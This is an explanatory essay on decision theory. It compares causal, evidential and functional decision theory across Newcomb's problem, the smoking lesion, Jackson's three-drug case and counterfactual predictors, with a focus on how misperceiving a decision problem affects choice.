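# Perceived and actual decision problems: what an agent should do when a predictor acts on what it would have done

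## How do causal, evidential and functional decision theory choose?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, human or otherwise, should choose when it is uncertain how its choice will turn out. Its rules are applied to a description of the agent's problem, and that description may be false. False descriptions cause the most trouble when the problem contains a predictor, a person or system that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses.

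Suppose an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A source the agent has good reason to trust mistakenly says that yesterday a predictor simulated the agent and put the million in the closed box only if the simulated agent left the $1,000 behind. The agent concludes that the simulation must have reasoned as it is reasoning now, so it leaves the $1,000 behind. In fact, the predictor tested the agent for a gene that correlates 99.9% with taking both boxes, and used the result to decide whether to put the million in the closed box. The agent's thoughts and actions today had no effect on its genes, and taking both boxes would have left it $1,000 better off whatever the closed box held.

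Both predictors come from *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Its author would take one box against the simulator and both against the gene test, and thinks that anyone who keeps taking one box against a crude predictor mistakenly models the predictor "as cleverer than it is". That is a mistake in the agent's beliefs, and it leaves open whether the choice was also a mistake, given what the trusted source had said.

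The *actual problem* consists of the real options, payoffs and predictor, including how the predictor forms and uses its prediction. The *perceived problem* consists of what the agent believes these to be. Any difference between the two problems is a *misperception*, whether or not the agent is to blame for it. The agent with the two boxes, for example, misperceived its problem through no fault of its own.

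### Expected value and Newcomb's problem

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. If she studies, she has no fun beforehand, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, she has some fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

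The student had to use a different probability of passing for each act. If she had used the same probability for both, not studying would have come out better whatever that probability was, because fun makes both passing and failing better. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of connection between act and outcome should make the probabilities differ. The disagreement doesn't affect the student's choice, because studying both helps cause a pass and is evidence that she will pass.

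In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle in which an action is evidence for something it doesn't cause, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it to his colleagues in 1969. The boxes are the same as above, but this time all the agent's beliefs about them are true. The predictor has already made its prediction and left. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and nothing if it expected the agent to take both ("two-boxing"). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the predictor's record at 99% correct. The agent wants only money, so we can measure value in dollars.

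| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers have argued about this table for more than fifty years. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 39% of the 1,071 academic philosophers who responded favored taking two boxes and 31% favored taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one.

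### Three ways to weigh the outcomes

Let U(a, s) be what the agent gets by doing act *a* when the world is in state *s* (here, closed box full or closed box empty). Under all three theories, the agent multiplies U(a, s) by a probability for each state, adds the results, and picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ in the probability they assign to each state.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the agent choose the act that, once known to be taken, gives the highest expected value:

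V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, the agent's confidence in *s* on learning that it has done *a*. On learning that it had taken one box, the agent would be 99% confident that the box was full. On learning that it had taken both, it would be 1% confident. The sums are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

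A follower of EDT therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure at one point.) EDT recommends the same choice even when the predictor is much less accurate. Schwarz's textbook uses an accuracy of 95% and calculates an expected payoff of $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. The two payoffs are equal only when accuracy falls to 50.05%. However, an agent already certain that it will take both boxes can't calculate an expected payoff for taking one, because conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined.

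Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the formula to Robert Stalnaker, who proposed in 1972 that the agent weigh each state by the probability of a conditional: if I were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain. A newer notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

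V(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s)

The operator "do" stands for an imagined intervention. The agent sets its act to *a* by hand, lets the change run forward to whatever the act causes, and holds everything else where it was. In Newcomb's problem the contents of the closed box are among the things that stay put, because the predictor packed the box before the agent chose. Call the probability that the box is full *p*. Then:

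- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *p* is, so an agent that follows CDT takes both boxes. If it understands itself, it also expects the predictor to have predicted this. It then sets *p* at about 0.01 and calculates an expected $11,000 from two-boxing and $10,000 from one-boxing. One-boxers actually collect $990,000 on average, far more than the $10,000 the agent expects from one-boxing, and CDT's critics emphasize this gap.

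Functional decision theory (FDT) shifts the object of choice. The agent treats its deciding as the running of a procedure, a fixed way of getting from beliefs and goals to an act, and asks which output of that procedure would have the best results wherever the procedure, or a prediction of it, is at work:

V(a) = Σ P(s | do(my procedure outputs a)) × U(a, s)

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both answers depend on the same arithmetic, so it would be silly to imagine one calculator correctly giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and they hold that a good predictor is related to the agent in the same way. When a follower of FDT imagines its procedure producing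 "take both", it must also imagine the predictor's model of that procedure producing "take both", in which case the closed box is 99% likely to be empty. The expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one.

Those are EDT's figures, but the route to them is different. The smoking lesion, an older case that Yudkowsky and Soares also work through, brings the difference out. In an imaginary world smoking does no harm. A lesion makes its carriers love smoking and, in 99% of them, also causes a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. With the names changed this is Newcomb's table again, and a follower of EDT, for whom smoking would be terrible news, refrains. A follower of CDT smokes, since smoking adds $1,000 and causes nothing bad.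 A follower of FDT smokes too, because a lesion does not contain a model of anyone's reasoning, and a different output from the agent's procedure would leave the lesion exactly where it was. (Some versions of EDT first let the agent take note of its own craving, after which the act itself is no further evidence of the lesion. Those versions smoke, and they two-box in Newcomb's problem.)

FDT is incomplete, as its inventors acknowledge. If a procedure in fact outputs "take one box", it does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it outputs "take both" means supposing something mathematically false. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. They call the related task of working out which things depend on which procedures perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Common sense is enough to settle these questions in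 Newcomb's problem, but it is less obvious that it is enough when the predictor is rough or partial.

CDT and EDT are the main academic positions. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which argues against both, calls them "the leading contenders". FDT comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and most of its supporters are outside philosophy departments. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* quotes a critic who can find at most one academic decision theorist who holds it, though the essay's author asks to be counted too.

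### Acts and policies

So far the agent has been choosing an act. Some problems make more sense if it chooses a policy.

An agent's *percept* is everything it sees and is told at the moment of choice. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every percept the agent might have. In Newcomb's problem, choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an act, because every agent gets the same percept (one open box, one closed box and the story about the predictor).

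In a variant of the problem, the closed box is transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. There are two possible percepts, a full box and an empty one, with two acts available for each, so the agent has four possible policies. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent that would take both boxes in either case will nearly always find the second box empty, because the predictor bases its decision on what the agent would do if it saw that box full. This is a *counterfactual predictor* because it forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, whereas the *straight predictor* in the standard problem forecasts what the agent will actually do.

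This is why a policy has to cover percepts that never occur. An ordinary example is a person who never receives a blackmail letter because their policy is to refuse any blackmailer.

Comparing acts and comparing policies can lead to opposite choices. An agent that sees a full box and compares acts would get $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one, so it takes both under either CDT or EDT. An agent could instead compare policies before it sees either box. Taking both boxes whatever it sees has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Leaving the $1,000 if it sees a full box and taking it if it sees an empty one has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

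FDT follows the second calculation. A follower of CDT or EDT who sees the full box rules out every possibility in which it is empty. A follower of FDT uses the observation to identify which output it is choosing, namely its output for the percept "full". It then considers what would follow if its procedure gave one answer or the other to that percept, including the chance that the percept would never have occurred. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent compares whole policies, but they add that this makes no difference in the cases they discuss.

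### Where the description comes from

Each of these calculations started from a description of the problem, with two boxes, set payoffs and a predictor that is right 99 times in 100. None of the three theories contains a test of whether that description is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates that the agent in Newcomb's problem knows all of the problem's features. Yudkowsky and Soares state that their probabilities and graphs represent what the agent believes about its situation, and that they chose to study only agents whose beliefs are accurate. They remark that one could give an agent a model in which it is playing checkers when it is really playing chess, but that the result would reveal little about its skill at making decisions.

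That seems a fair way to compare theories, but the condition is hard to meet, and the smoking lesion, a famous case against EDT, violates it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if the agent lives in a population of EDT followers, none of them smoke, so smoking can't correlate with the lesion. The agent in the example is therefore acting on a false belief about its own world, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers drop the example.

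The theories also require different information about the decision problem, so the same misperception can matter under one theory and not under another. EDT in its simple form requires only probabilities. CDT requires probabilities and an account of what causes what. FDT requires an account of what depends on the agent's procedure, including simulations and other people's models of the agent as well as ordinary effects. The agent in the earlier example believed it faced a simulator but actually faced a gene test. If both predictors are equally accurate, an agent following simple EDT takes one box against either. An agent following CDT takes both boxes against either, because its choice doesn't cause either predictor's verdict. The mistake about the predictor changes the choice only for an agent following FDT.

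The agent can also make the opposite mistake, believing that the predictor used a gene test when it actually ran a simulation. An accurate simulation shares this false belief and two-boxes because of it. The predictor sees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent's false belief about its problem helps determine what is in the box.

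## Should a choice be judged by the problem the agent perceives or the one it is in?

A trusted source wrongly told the agent with the two boxes that the predictor had run a simulation, so the agent took only one box and left $1,000 behind. By FDT's standards, it chose well in its perceived problem and badly in its actual one. Whether it did what it ought to have done depends on the sense of "ought", and the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three. In the *fact-relative* sense, an agent ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, including those nobody knows. In the *evidence-relative* sense, it ought to do what is best given its evidence. In the *belief-relative* sense, it ought to do what is best given its beliefs, however it came to hold them. The agent ought to have taken both boxes in the fact-relative sense, but only one in the evidence-relative and belief-relative senses.

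### Three drugs

In 1991, Frank Jackson published a famous case against judging a choice by the facts. A doctor is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Let a cure be worth 100, relief 90 and death 0.

| | B is the cure | C is the cure | Expected value at 50:50 |
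|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Give B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Give C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The doctor should give A. B would be the better choice only if she were more than 90% confident that it was the cure. The gap between a rash and death is surely larger than this scale shows, which strengthens the case for A. Yet she is certain that A is not the best drug on the facts, because one of the other two would cure the patient completely.

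If the case is changed slightly, what the doctor ought to do differs under each of the three senses of "ought". Suppose her notes state that nobody can tell whether B or C is the cure, but she misremembers a lecture and is convinced that it is B. The cure is in fact C. She ought to give B on her beliefs, A on her evidence and C on the facts.

Objectivists hold that "ought" is always fact-relative. Kolodny and MacFarlane's *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) tests that view on a case with the same structure as Jackson's. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody above ground knows which, and flood water is coming. Blocking one shaft saves all ten if the rescuers pick correctly and none if they don't. The rescuers should block neither shaft, in which case one miner drowns and nine live.

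The usual objectivist reply comes from G. E. Moore, who held in 1912 that we can be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is very probably the best thing to do, even if it turns out not to be. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that this can't help the rescuers, who know for certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best act on the facts. They doubt the reply even in ordinary cases. A driver comes to a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding straight through is very probably the best act on the facts, but the driver still shouldn't do it. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding through might be fine, although the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would be the same. The philosopher Allan Gibbard argues that fact-relative oughts only rank acts from better to worse, while a choice under uncertainty also depends on how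 much better or worse they are.

An objectivist can consistently hold that the doctor ought to give the cure, and that A is merely the sensible thing to give when she can't tell what she ought to give. But then the rule that guides her isn't a rule about what she ought to do, and decision theory is about the rule that guides choice.

### Advice from someone who knows more

The evidence-relative sense has its own difficulty, which is explaining advice from someone better informed. A rescuer concludes that she ought to block neither shaft. Someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" always meant "best on the rescuer's evidence", the adviser would knowingly be saying something false. One could answer that hearing the reply gives the rescuer new evidence, which makes the reply true. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the adviser would then be describing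 what she ought to do a moment later, not disagreeing with her. The answer also fails if she distrusts the adviser, because then she doesn't learn where the miners are.

Giving "ought" two meanings, one for the rescuer and one for the adviser, leaves them talking past each other. Two meanings also aren't enough. Suppose the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better. She sees that blocking A will cost one life wherever they are, while blocking neither will save all ten or drown all ten. She tells the rescuer to block A. This is best on her evidence, but not on the rescuer's evidence or on the facts. On the facts, the best act is to block neither shaft if the miners are in A and to block B if they are in B. Cases like this one keep adding to the "annoying profusion of oughts" that Jackson had complained of.

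Kolodny and MacFarlane propose a single "ought" whose truth depends on a body of information. "If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A" is true because the supposition temporarily adds the miners' location to the information. The rescuers also know that the miners are in A or in B, but they can't conclude that they ought to block one of the shafts, because they don't know which one the miners are in. The drawback is that *modus ponens*, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is no longer valid for every sentence containing "ought". Philosophers of language are still working on how to build information into the word's meaning, most recently in Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026).

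On this kind of account, an observer who knows about the gene test can correctly judge that the agent ought to take both boxes, while the agent correctly concludes from its own information that it ought to take one. But the observer's knowledge can't help the agent until someone passes it on.

### The friend who can see into the box

In Newcomb's problem, judging by the facts seems to favor two-boxing. A friend who had looked inside the closed box would want the agent to take both boxes, whatever she saw. The agent would leave with $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the closed box was full, and with $1,000 rather than nothing if it was empty. The agent has no such friend, but it already knows what she would advise.

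Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, finds this persuasive and states the principle behind it: if you would prefer one act to another whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it without knowing the answer. Here, preferring an act means thinking it the better choice. Schwarz accepts that the principle fails if "prefer" means "would be happier to learn that I had done it".

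Jackson's case doesn't undermine this argument. A colleague who knew which drug was the cure would recommend either B or C, and the doctor can't predict which, whereas the friend at the box gives the same advice whatever she sees. Spencer and Wells (2017), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, also argue for two-boxing on the grounds that it maximizes actual value. They prefer this to the standard argument, which relies on a causal dominance principle they think is false.

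*Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* disputes the idea that fact-relative oughts have special authority once we know what they are. The argument relies on a monotonicity principle, roughly that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever doing it involves. The doctor knows that on the facts she ought to give the cure, and giving the cure involves giving B or C. By this principle, she also knows that on the facts she ought to give B or C, but if she acted on that knowledge she would be gambling with the patient's life. The friend's advice avoids this particular problem because it picks out a single act.

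Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, explains one-boxing's wide appeal by an illusion of control, and illustrates it with two boxes, Lefty and Righty, that always hold the same amount. Each holds $100 if an accurate predictor foresaw that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 if it foresaw Righty. An agent that follows EDT values Lefty at $100 and Righty at $10, so it would pay up to $90 to take Lefty. A friend who can see $100 in each box would know that it was wasting that money. On the causal view that Gallow defends, leaning toward Lefty changes what the agent should believe about the boxes' contents but not the contents themselves.

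Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has tried to refute the friend argument with the case of a soldier who can spend his money on armor or on drink the night before a battle. Armor would greatly improve his chances of survival, and he values his life far more than drink, so he should buy the armor. But if a time traveler told him he was going to die, Ahmed reasons, armor would be a waste of money, and if the time traveler told him he was going to live, he wouldn't need it. He would therefore prefer drink whichever answer he heard, even though he is right to prefer armor when he hasn't heard either.

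Schwarz doesn't accept that the soldier should settle on drink when he hears that he will die. Suppose that half of unarmored soldiers die and a tenth of armored ones, and that armor never gets anyone killed. Then armor would have saved four in five of the unarmored soldiers who die. A soldier who has chosen drink should therefore expect to die of a blow that armor would have stopped, and he can hardly be content with his decision. Schwarz suspects that intuitions about the soldier divide the same way as intuitions about Newcomb's problem. If so, the example persuades only people who were already one-boxers.

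One-boxers have a better reply: the relevant facts include how the money got into the box. Schmidtz (2008) gives a version of this reply based on how we draw up the decision table. If we sort the possibilities by the contents of the box, two-boxing looks better in every column, but sorting them this way is a mistake if the probability of each column depends on the act. We can sort them instead by whether the predictor was right.

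| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is now better in both columns, and with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. The same reasoning applies to the friend's advice. Doing what a friend who could see the contents would advise is a policy, and the predictor can foresee that the agent will follow it. Agents who follow it average $11,000, while agents who leave the $1,000 average $990,000.

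A two-boxer will answer that the friend will still advise taking both boxes if we tell her the whole history of the box, including the simulation. This is true, so the dispute must be about what would have been in the box if the agent had chosen differently, not about which facts the friend has. Under CDT, the contents would have been the same. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, defends a one-boxer who has just won the million and rejects this, maintaining that she would have received only $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. Followers of FDT agree with her, because they suppose that the prediction would have changed along with the output of their procedure. The friend can't settle this by looking, since she can see only what is there. Judging by the facts favors two-boxing only for someone who already compares acts the way CDT does.

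EDT may be incompatible with fact-relative oughts. In *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, Ahmed and Spencer (2019) argue that if options have objective values, an agent must always be permitted to choose an option it is certain is best, and that EDT sometimes forbids this. They disagree about what to conclude. According to Schwarz, Ahmed thinks there is no such thing as objective rightness.

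### Two problems, one percept

Even if we could agree on which act is best given the facts, no agent could follow the natural instruction, "Optimize for your actual problem," as it stands.

If an agent with policy π receives the same percept *o* in two different problems, it does π(*o*) in both. Suppose one-boxing is best in one problem and two-boxing is best in the other. The instruction to do what is best in the actual problem then requires π(*o*) to be two different acts, but a function has only one value for each input. Randomizing doesn't help, because the agent would use the same probabilities in both problems.

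The agent with the trusted source was in this position, since it would have heard the same words whether the predictor had run a simulation or tested for a gene. A follower of FDT would like to take one box against the simulator and both against the gene test, but no policy achieves that when the percepts are identical. In Jackson's case, the doctor's policies are to give A, B or C, or to draw lots among them, and the best of these is worth 90. "Give the cure" would be worth 100, but it describes a result and is not one of the doctor's policies.

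The actual problem can still score a choice afterwards. An observer who knows about the gene test can work out that the agent ended up $1,000 short, and one who knows that C was the cure can work out that the doctor fell 10 short. To turn such scores into guidance, we have to average them over all the problems that would produce the same percept, weighting each by its probability. The agent can get those probabilities only from its evidence, so the result is an evidence-relative ought. (When a predictor is at work, the probabilities may also depend on the agent's policy.)

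### Bad luck, error and looking first

An agent can do nothing wrong and still get less than the best act would have given it. Suppose an agent correctly believes that the predictor is 99% accurate, takes one box and finds it empty. It was unlucky but made no error. The agent with the trusted source made a blameless error, because its evidence supported its mistaken view of the problem. The doctor who misremembered the lecture made a careless error, because checking her notes would have corrected it.

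The doctor's choice of B made sense given what she believed, so the fault was in her belief. Price quotes the philosopher Paul Horwich on a "systematic equivocation" in how people use the word "irrational". They call an act irrational when it doesn't fit the agent's beliefs, and also when it fits them perfectly but the beliefs are irrational. The outcome is a poor guide to either kind of fault. If B had happened to be the cure, the careless doctor would have scored 100, more than a careful colleague who gave A.

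The careful colleague is uncertain but not mistaken, so she should consider finding out more before she prescribes. A test that always identified the cure would raise her expected value from 90 to 100, so it is worth up to 10. A test that is right 95% of the time is worth up to 5, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because she would do better to give A whatever the result. An agent should investigate when some possible finding would change its choice and the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks of investigating. That judgment is also relative to the agent's evidence, and the agent can get it wrong. If a pharmacist at the next desk knows which drug is which, a doctor who prescribes A without asking is careless, even though A is the right drug on her evidence.

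How much the agent with the boxes should spend on checking its source depends on its decision theory. If it follows FDT and thinks there is a 1% chance that the source is wrong and the predictor used a gene test, a check is worth at most 0.01 × $1,000 = $10, because it would gain $1,000 by discovering the error and then taking both boxes. An agent that follows CDT would take both boxes anyway, so it should pay nothing. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows EDT would pay to keep the well-informed friend quiet, because it would take both boxes after hearing either report, and a good predictor would have foreseen that.

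### Is the agent that refuses to smoke at fault?

In the smoking lesion problem, an agent that follows simple EDT gives up smoking, which is harmless and worth $1,000 to it, because smoking is evidence of the lesion and so of a cancer the agent would pay $1,000,000 to avoid. Whether this counts against the theory, as critics say it does, depends on what the agent knows.

Suppose the agent hasn't been told about the lesion and knows only that 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get the cancer. The obvious explanation is that smoking causes the cancer, and an agent that refuses to smoke for this reason makes a blameless error that costs it $1,000. A follower of CDT would very likely make the same error. If smoking does cause the cancer, it raises the risk by 98 percentage points, for an expected loss of $980,000. Smoking is worth the risk only if the probability that it causes the cancer is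 below 1,000/980,000, or about one in a thousand. Few people who had seen those statistics would be that confident that smoking was harmless, so the uninformed agent's refusal is no evidence against EDT in particular.

Once agents are told about the lesion, those that follow CDT or FDT start smoking. An agent that follows simple EDT still refuses, because 99% of smokers still get cancer. Price, who is sympathetic to EDT, thinks such an agent has made "a mistaken probabilistic inference, not a mistaken decision". If the lesion affects choices through desires, the agent can already tell from its craving that it may have the lesion, and its choice adds no further evidence.

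Price also suggests a test in which a random device assigns some people to smoke and others not to. The lesion would be equally common in both groups. He argues that an agent should regard its own choice in the same way, since it can't treat the choice as already predictable from its causes while it is deliberating. An evidential agent that reasons like this will smoke. Price admits that the test isn't foolproof, because a hidden common cause might affect even a device that seems random.

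David Lewis, a two-boxer, granted that the argument from craving works for agents who know their own minds completely, but he saw no reason to restrict decision theory to them. An agent that can't detect its own craving might learn something from its choice. One answer, using Horwich's distinction, is that such an agent's beliefs may be at fault while its rule for choosing is sound. One can also stipulate that nothing the agent can notice about itself reveals the lesion. Horwich thinks such cases are too unrealistic for our intuitions about them to carry much authority.

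These defenses don't work for an agent that feeds population statistics straight into EDT's formula. It refuses to smoke both before and after it hears about the lesion, because the statistics don't change. After that, it has the information it needs but doesn't use it, so a misperception no longer excuses its refusal.

Price's test also gives different results for different predictors. If a seer could foresee even choices made by a random device, people assigned to take one box would still get rich, and Price would take one box. A more believable predictor, who extrapolates from the way people think, would predict random choices badly. Price thinks an evidential agent should take both boxes against that predictor. An FDT agent would take one box if the predictor modeled the agent's reasoning well enough, so the two agents could disagree without either misperceiving the problem.

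## What is a counterfactual predictor, and what must an agent know about it?

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts on its forecast out of sight, so the agent sees the same closed box whatever the forecast is. If the box is transparent, the predictor needs to know what the agent will see in order to forecast its choice, but what the agent will see depends on that forecast.

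The essay *Decision Theory is multifaceted* illustrates this difficulty with an example. A person is about to choose between two options, M and N. A perfect predictor writes the letter it expects the person to choose on a piece of paper and hands it over. Nothing seems to stop the person from reading the letter and choosing the other option, and the perfect predictor would always be wrong about anyone who did this. Writing down odds instead doesn't help, because someone could choose M if the odds give N any chance, and N if they give it none.

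Let π be the person's policy, so that π(M) is what they choose after reading M. An announced forecast *x* comes true only if π(*x*) = *x*. A contrary person has π(M) = N and π(N) = M, so neither letter satisfies the equation. A suggestible person has π(M) = M and π(N) = N, so both letters satisfy it, and the predictor determines the choice by what it writes. Yet both people are perfectly predictable. A reply posted under the essay points out that the predictor may know exactly what the contrary person will do after reading M, N or a blank sheet. It must settle what it will write before it can forecast the choice.

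A counterfactual predictor fixes a percept *o\**, works out π(*o\**), and arranges the real situation according to the answer. A straight predictor needs only π(*o*), where *o* is the percept the agent will get in any case. A predictor is counterfactual if the predicted situation can differ from the real one, even if the two turn out to be the same. In the variant with the transparent box, the predicted situation is that the agent sees a full box. This happens if the agent would then leave the $1,000, but if it would take both boxes, it sees an empty one instead. Parfit's hitchhiker, discussed below, involves a counterfactual predictor, and so does the Bomb case, in which the agent learns from a note what the predictor expected.

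### What the predicted agent sees

Suppose the predictor runs a simulation in which it shows the agent a full box and tells it that the prediction is over and the money is there to take. Both claims are false because the prediction is still going on and there is no money yet. But the predictor can't tell the truth. An agent that could recognize the simulation would leave the $1,000 in the simulation and take both boxes in reality, for a total of $1,001,000. Announcing "this is a simulation" would also change what the agent perceives, so the predictor would learn how the agent responds to that announcement, not how it responds to a full box.

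*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) points out that the predictor may be able to work out the agent's choice by high-level reasoning, without simulating anything. It still has to reason about an agent that believes it is looking at a million dollars.

The agent's response to that percept depends on how it understands its problem. As with the agent that mistook a simulation for a gene test, an accurate forecast reflects the agent's mistakes, and these can leave the agent much worse off even if it never gets the chance to actually make them.

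An agent that sees a full box can naturally make one such mistake. It concludes that the predictor has already filled the box, and infers that nothing it does now can affect the money. If the agent is in the simulation, the predictor has not yet filled the box, and the agent has no way to tell. An agent that always concludes that what it sees is real will be wrong in every simulation, and the predictor acts on what the agent does there.

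This possibility could give even a follower of CDT a reason to leave the $1,000. Suppose the agent thinks it may be the simulation and cares how much the real agent gets. If the agent is real, taking both boxes gains $1,000. If it is the simulation, taking both boxes causes the real box to be empty and costs the real agent about $1,000,000. The agent should then leave the $1,000 if it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is more than about one in a thousand. The argument does not apply if the predictor works by some other method, or if the agent is sure that it is real. The calculations below assume that followers of CDT are sure they are real.

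### Two predictors and four policies

Let both boxes be transparent, with $1,000 always in the small one, and let the predictor be perfect. Someone tells the agent that the predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected the agent to take only that box. This leaves out what the agent was supposed to be looking at. Two different predictors fit the description:

- Predictor A fills the large box if the agent would take one box on seeing it full.
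- Predictor B fills the large box if the agent would take one box on seeing it empty.

MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent who agrees that problems with predictors need a more detailed specification and guesses that game theorists would then get them right. The missing detail matters a great deal here. The agent has four policies. We write "one/two" for taking one box if the large box is full and two if it is empty, and name the other three the same way.

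| Policy (if full/if empty) | Against predictor A | Against predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| One/one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One/two | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two/one | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Two/two | $1,000 | $1,000 |

To find each payoff, we work out what the predictor expects, then what the agent sees, then what the agent does. Under the two/one policy, Predictor A considers what the agent would do if it saw a full box, expects it to take both boxes, and leaves the large box empty. The agent sees an empty box, takes only that one, and gets nothing. Predictor B considers what the agent would do if it saw an empty box, expects it to take only that one, and fills the large box. The agent sees a full box and takes both, for $1,001,000.

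An agent that knows it faces B should therefore choose two/one. An agent that has mistaken A for B will choose the same policy and get nothing, when it could have had $1 million. The opposite mistake can be just as bad, because one/one and one/two tie against A. An agent that has mistaken B for A therefore has no reason to avoid one/two, which earns only $1,000 from B.

One/one earns $1,000,000 from either predictor. An agent that hasn't yet looked at the boxes and isn't sure who filled them gives up at most $1,000 by choosing one/one. Two/one has a higher expected value only if the agent is more than 99.9% confident that it faces B. One/two does slightly better than one/one against A if A sometimes errs, because the agent picks up the $1,000 when A wrongly leaves the large box empty. If A is right 99% of the time, one/two averages $990,010, which is $10 more than one/one. But if B is also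 right 99% of the time, one/two averages only $10,990 against B, so a chance of about one in 98,000 that the predictor is B is enough to cancel the $10 advantage.

A follower of CDT doesn't need to know which predictor it faces. It takes both boxes whatever it sees and whichever predictor it thinks it faces, so its policy is always two/two, which earns $1,000 from either predictor.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that it is rational to take both boxes when they are transparent, but accepts that almost everyone who takes only one box gets a million. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent, so they consider one-boxers rational.

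Predictor B complicates this picture of rich one-boxers and poor two-boxers. The agent that does best against B sees a full box and takes both, as a follower of CDT would if it saw a full box. The two agents differ only in what they would do if they saw an empty box, which the richer agent never does. The richer agent gets the $1,000,000 because it would leave the $1,000 behind if the box were empty, but an observer who watched it take both boxes could conclude that two-boxing pays.

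That willingness is hard to sustain. The agent that mistook A for B and chose two/one believes that a perfect predictor fills the large box for agents like itself, but it finds the box empty. According to its beliefs, this can't happen, so the sensible conclusion is that it was wrong about the predictor and might as well take the $1,000. But if it would reason this way whenever it saw an empty box, its policy was two/two all along. If the predictor really had been B, it would have foreseen this reasoning and left the box empty. So an agent can get the million from B only if it would take only one box in a situation that it is sure will never arise.

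### The hitchhiker and the perfect driver

A story that goes back to Parfit raises the question of what it means to predict behavior in such a situation. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a passing driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her once they get there. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong sets the price of the ride at 50 and the loss from being left in the desert at 1,000,000, which we can treat as dollars.

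Once the hitchhiker is in town, paying gains him nothing. If he follows CDT, he would refuse to pay. He would also refuse if he followed EDT, because by then he would already know that he was safe. In either case, the driver leaves him in the desert. If he follows FDT, he would pay, so the driver takes him to town and he loses $50 instead of $1,000,000. The driver doesn't have to predict very accurately. If she misjudges payers and refusers equally often, it is better to be a payer as long as she is right more than 50.00125% of the time.

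The hitchhiker may not be able to look trustworthy at will, but he might still become willing to pay, perhaps by thinking about how grateful he will be to the driver.

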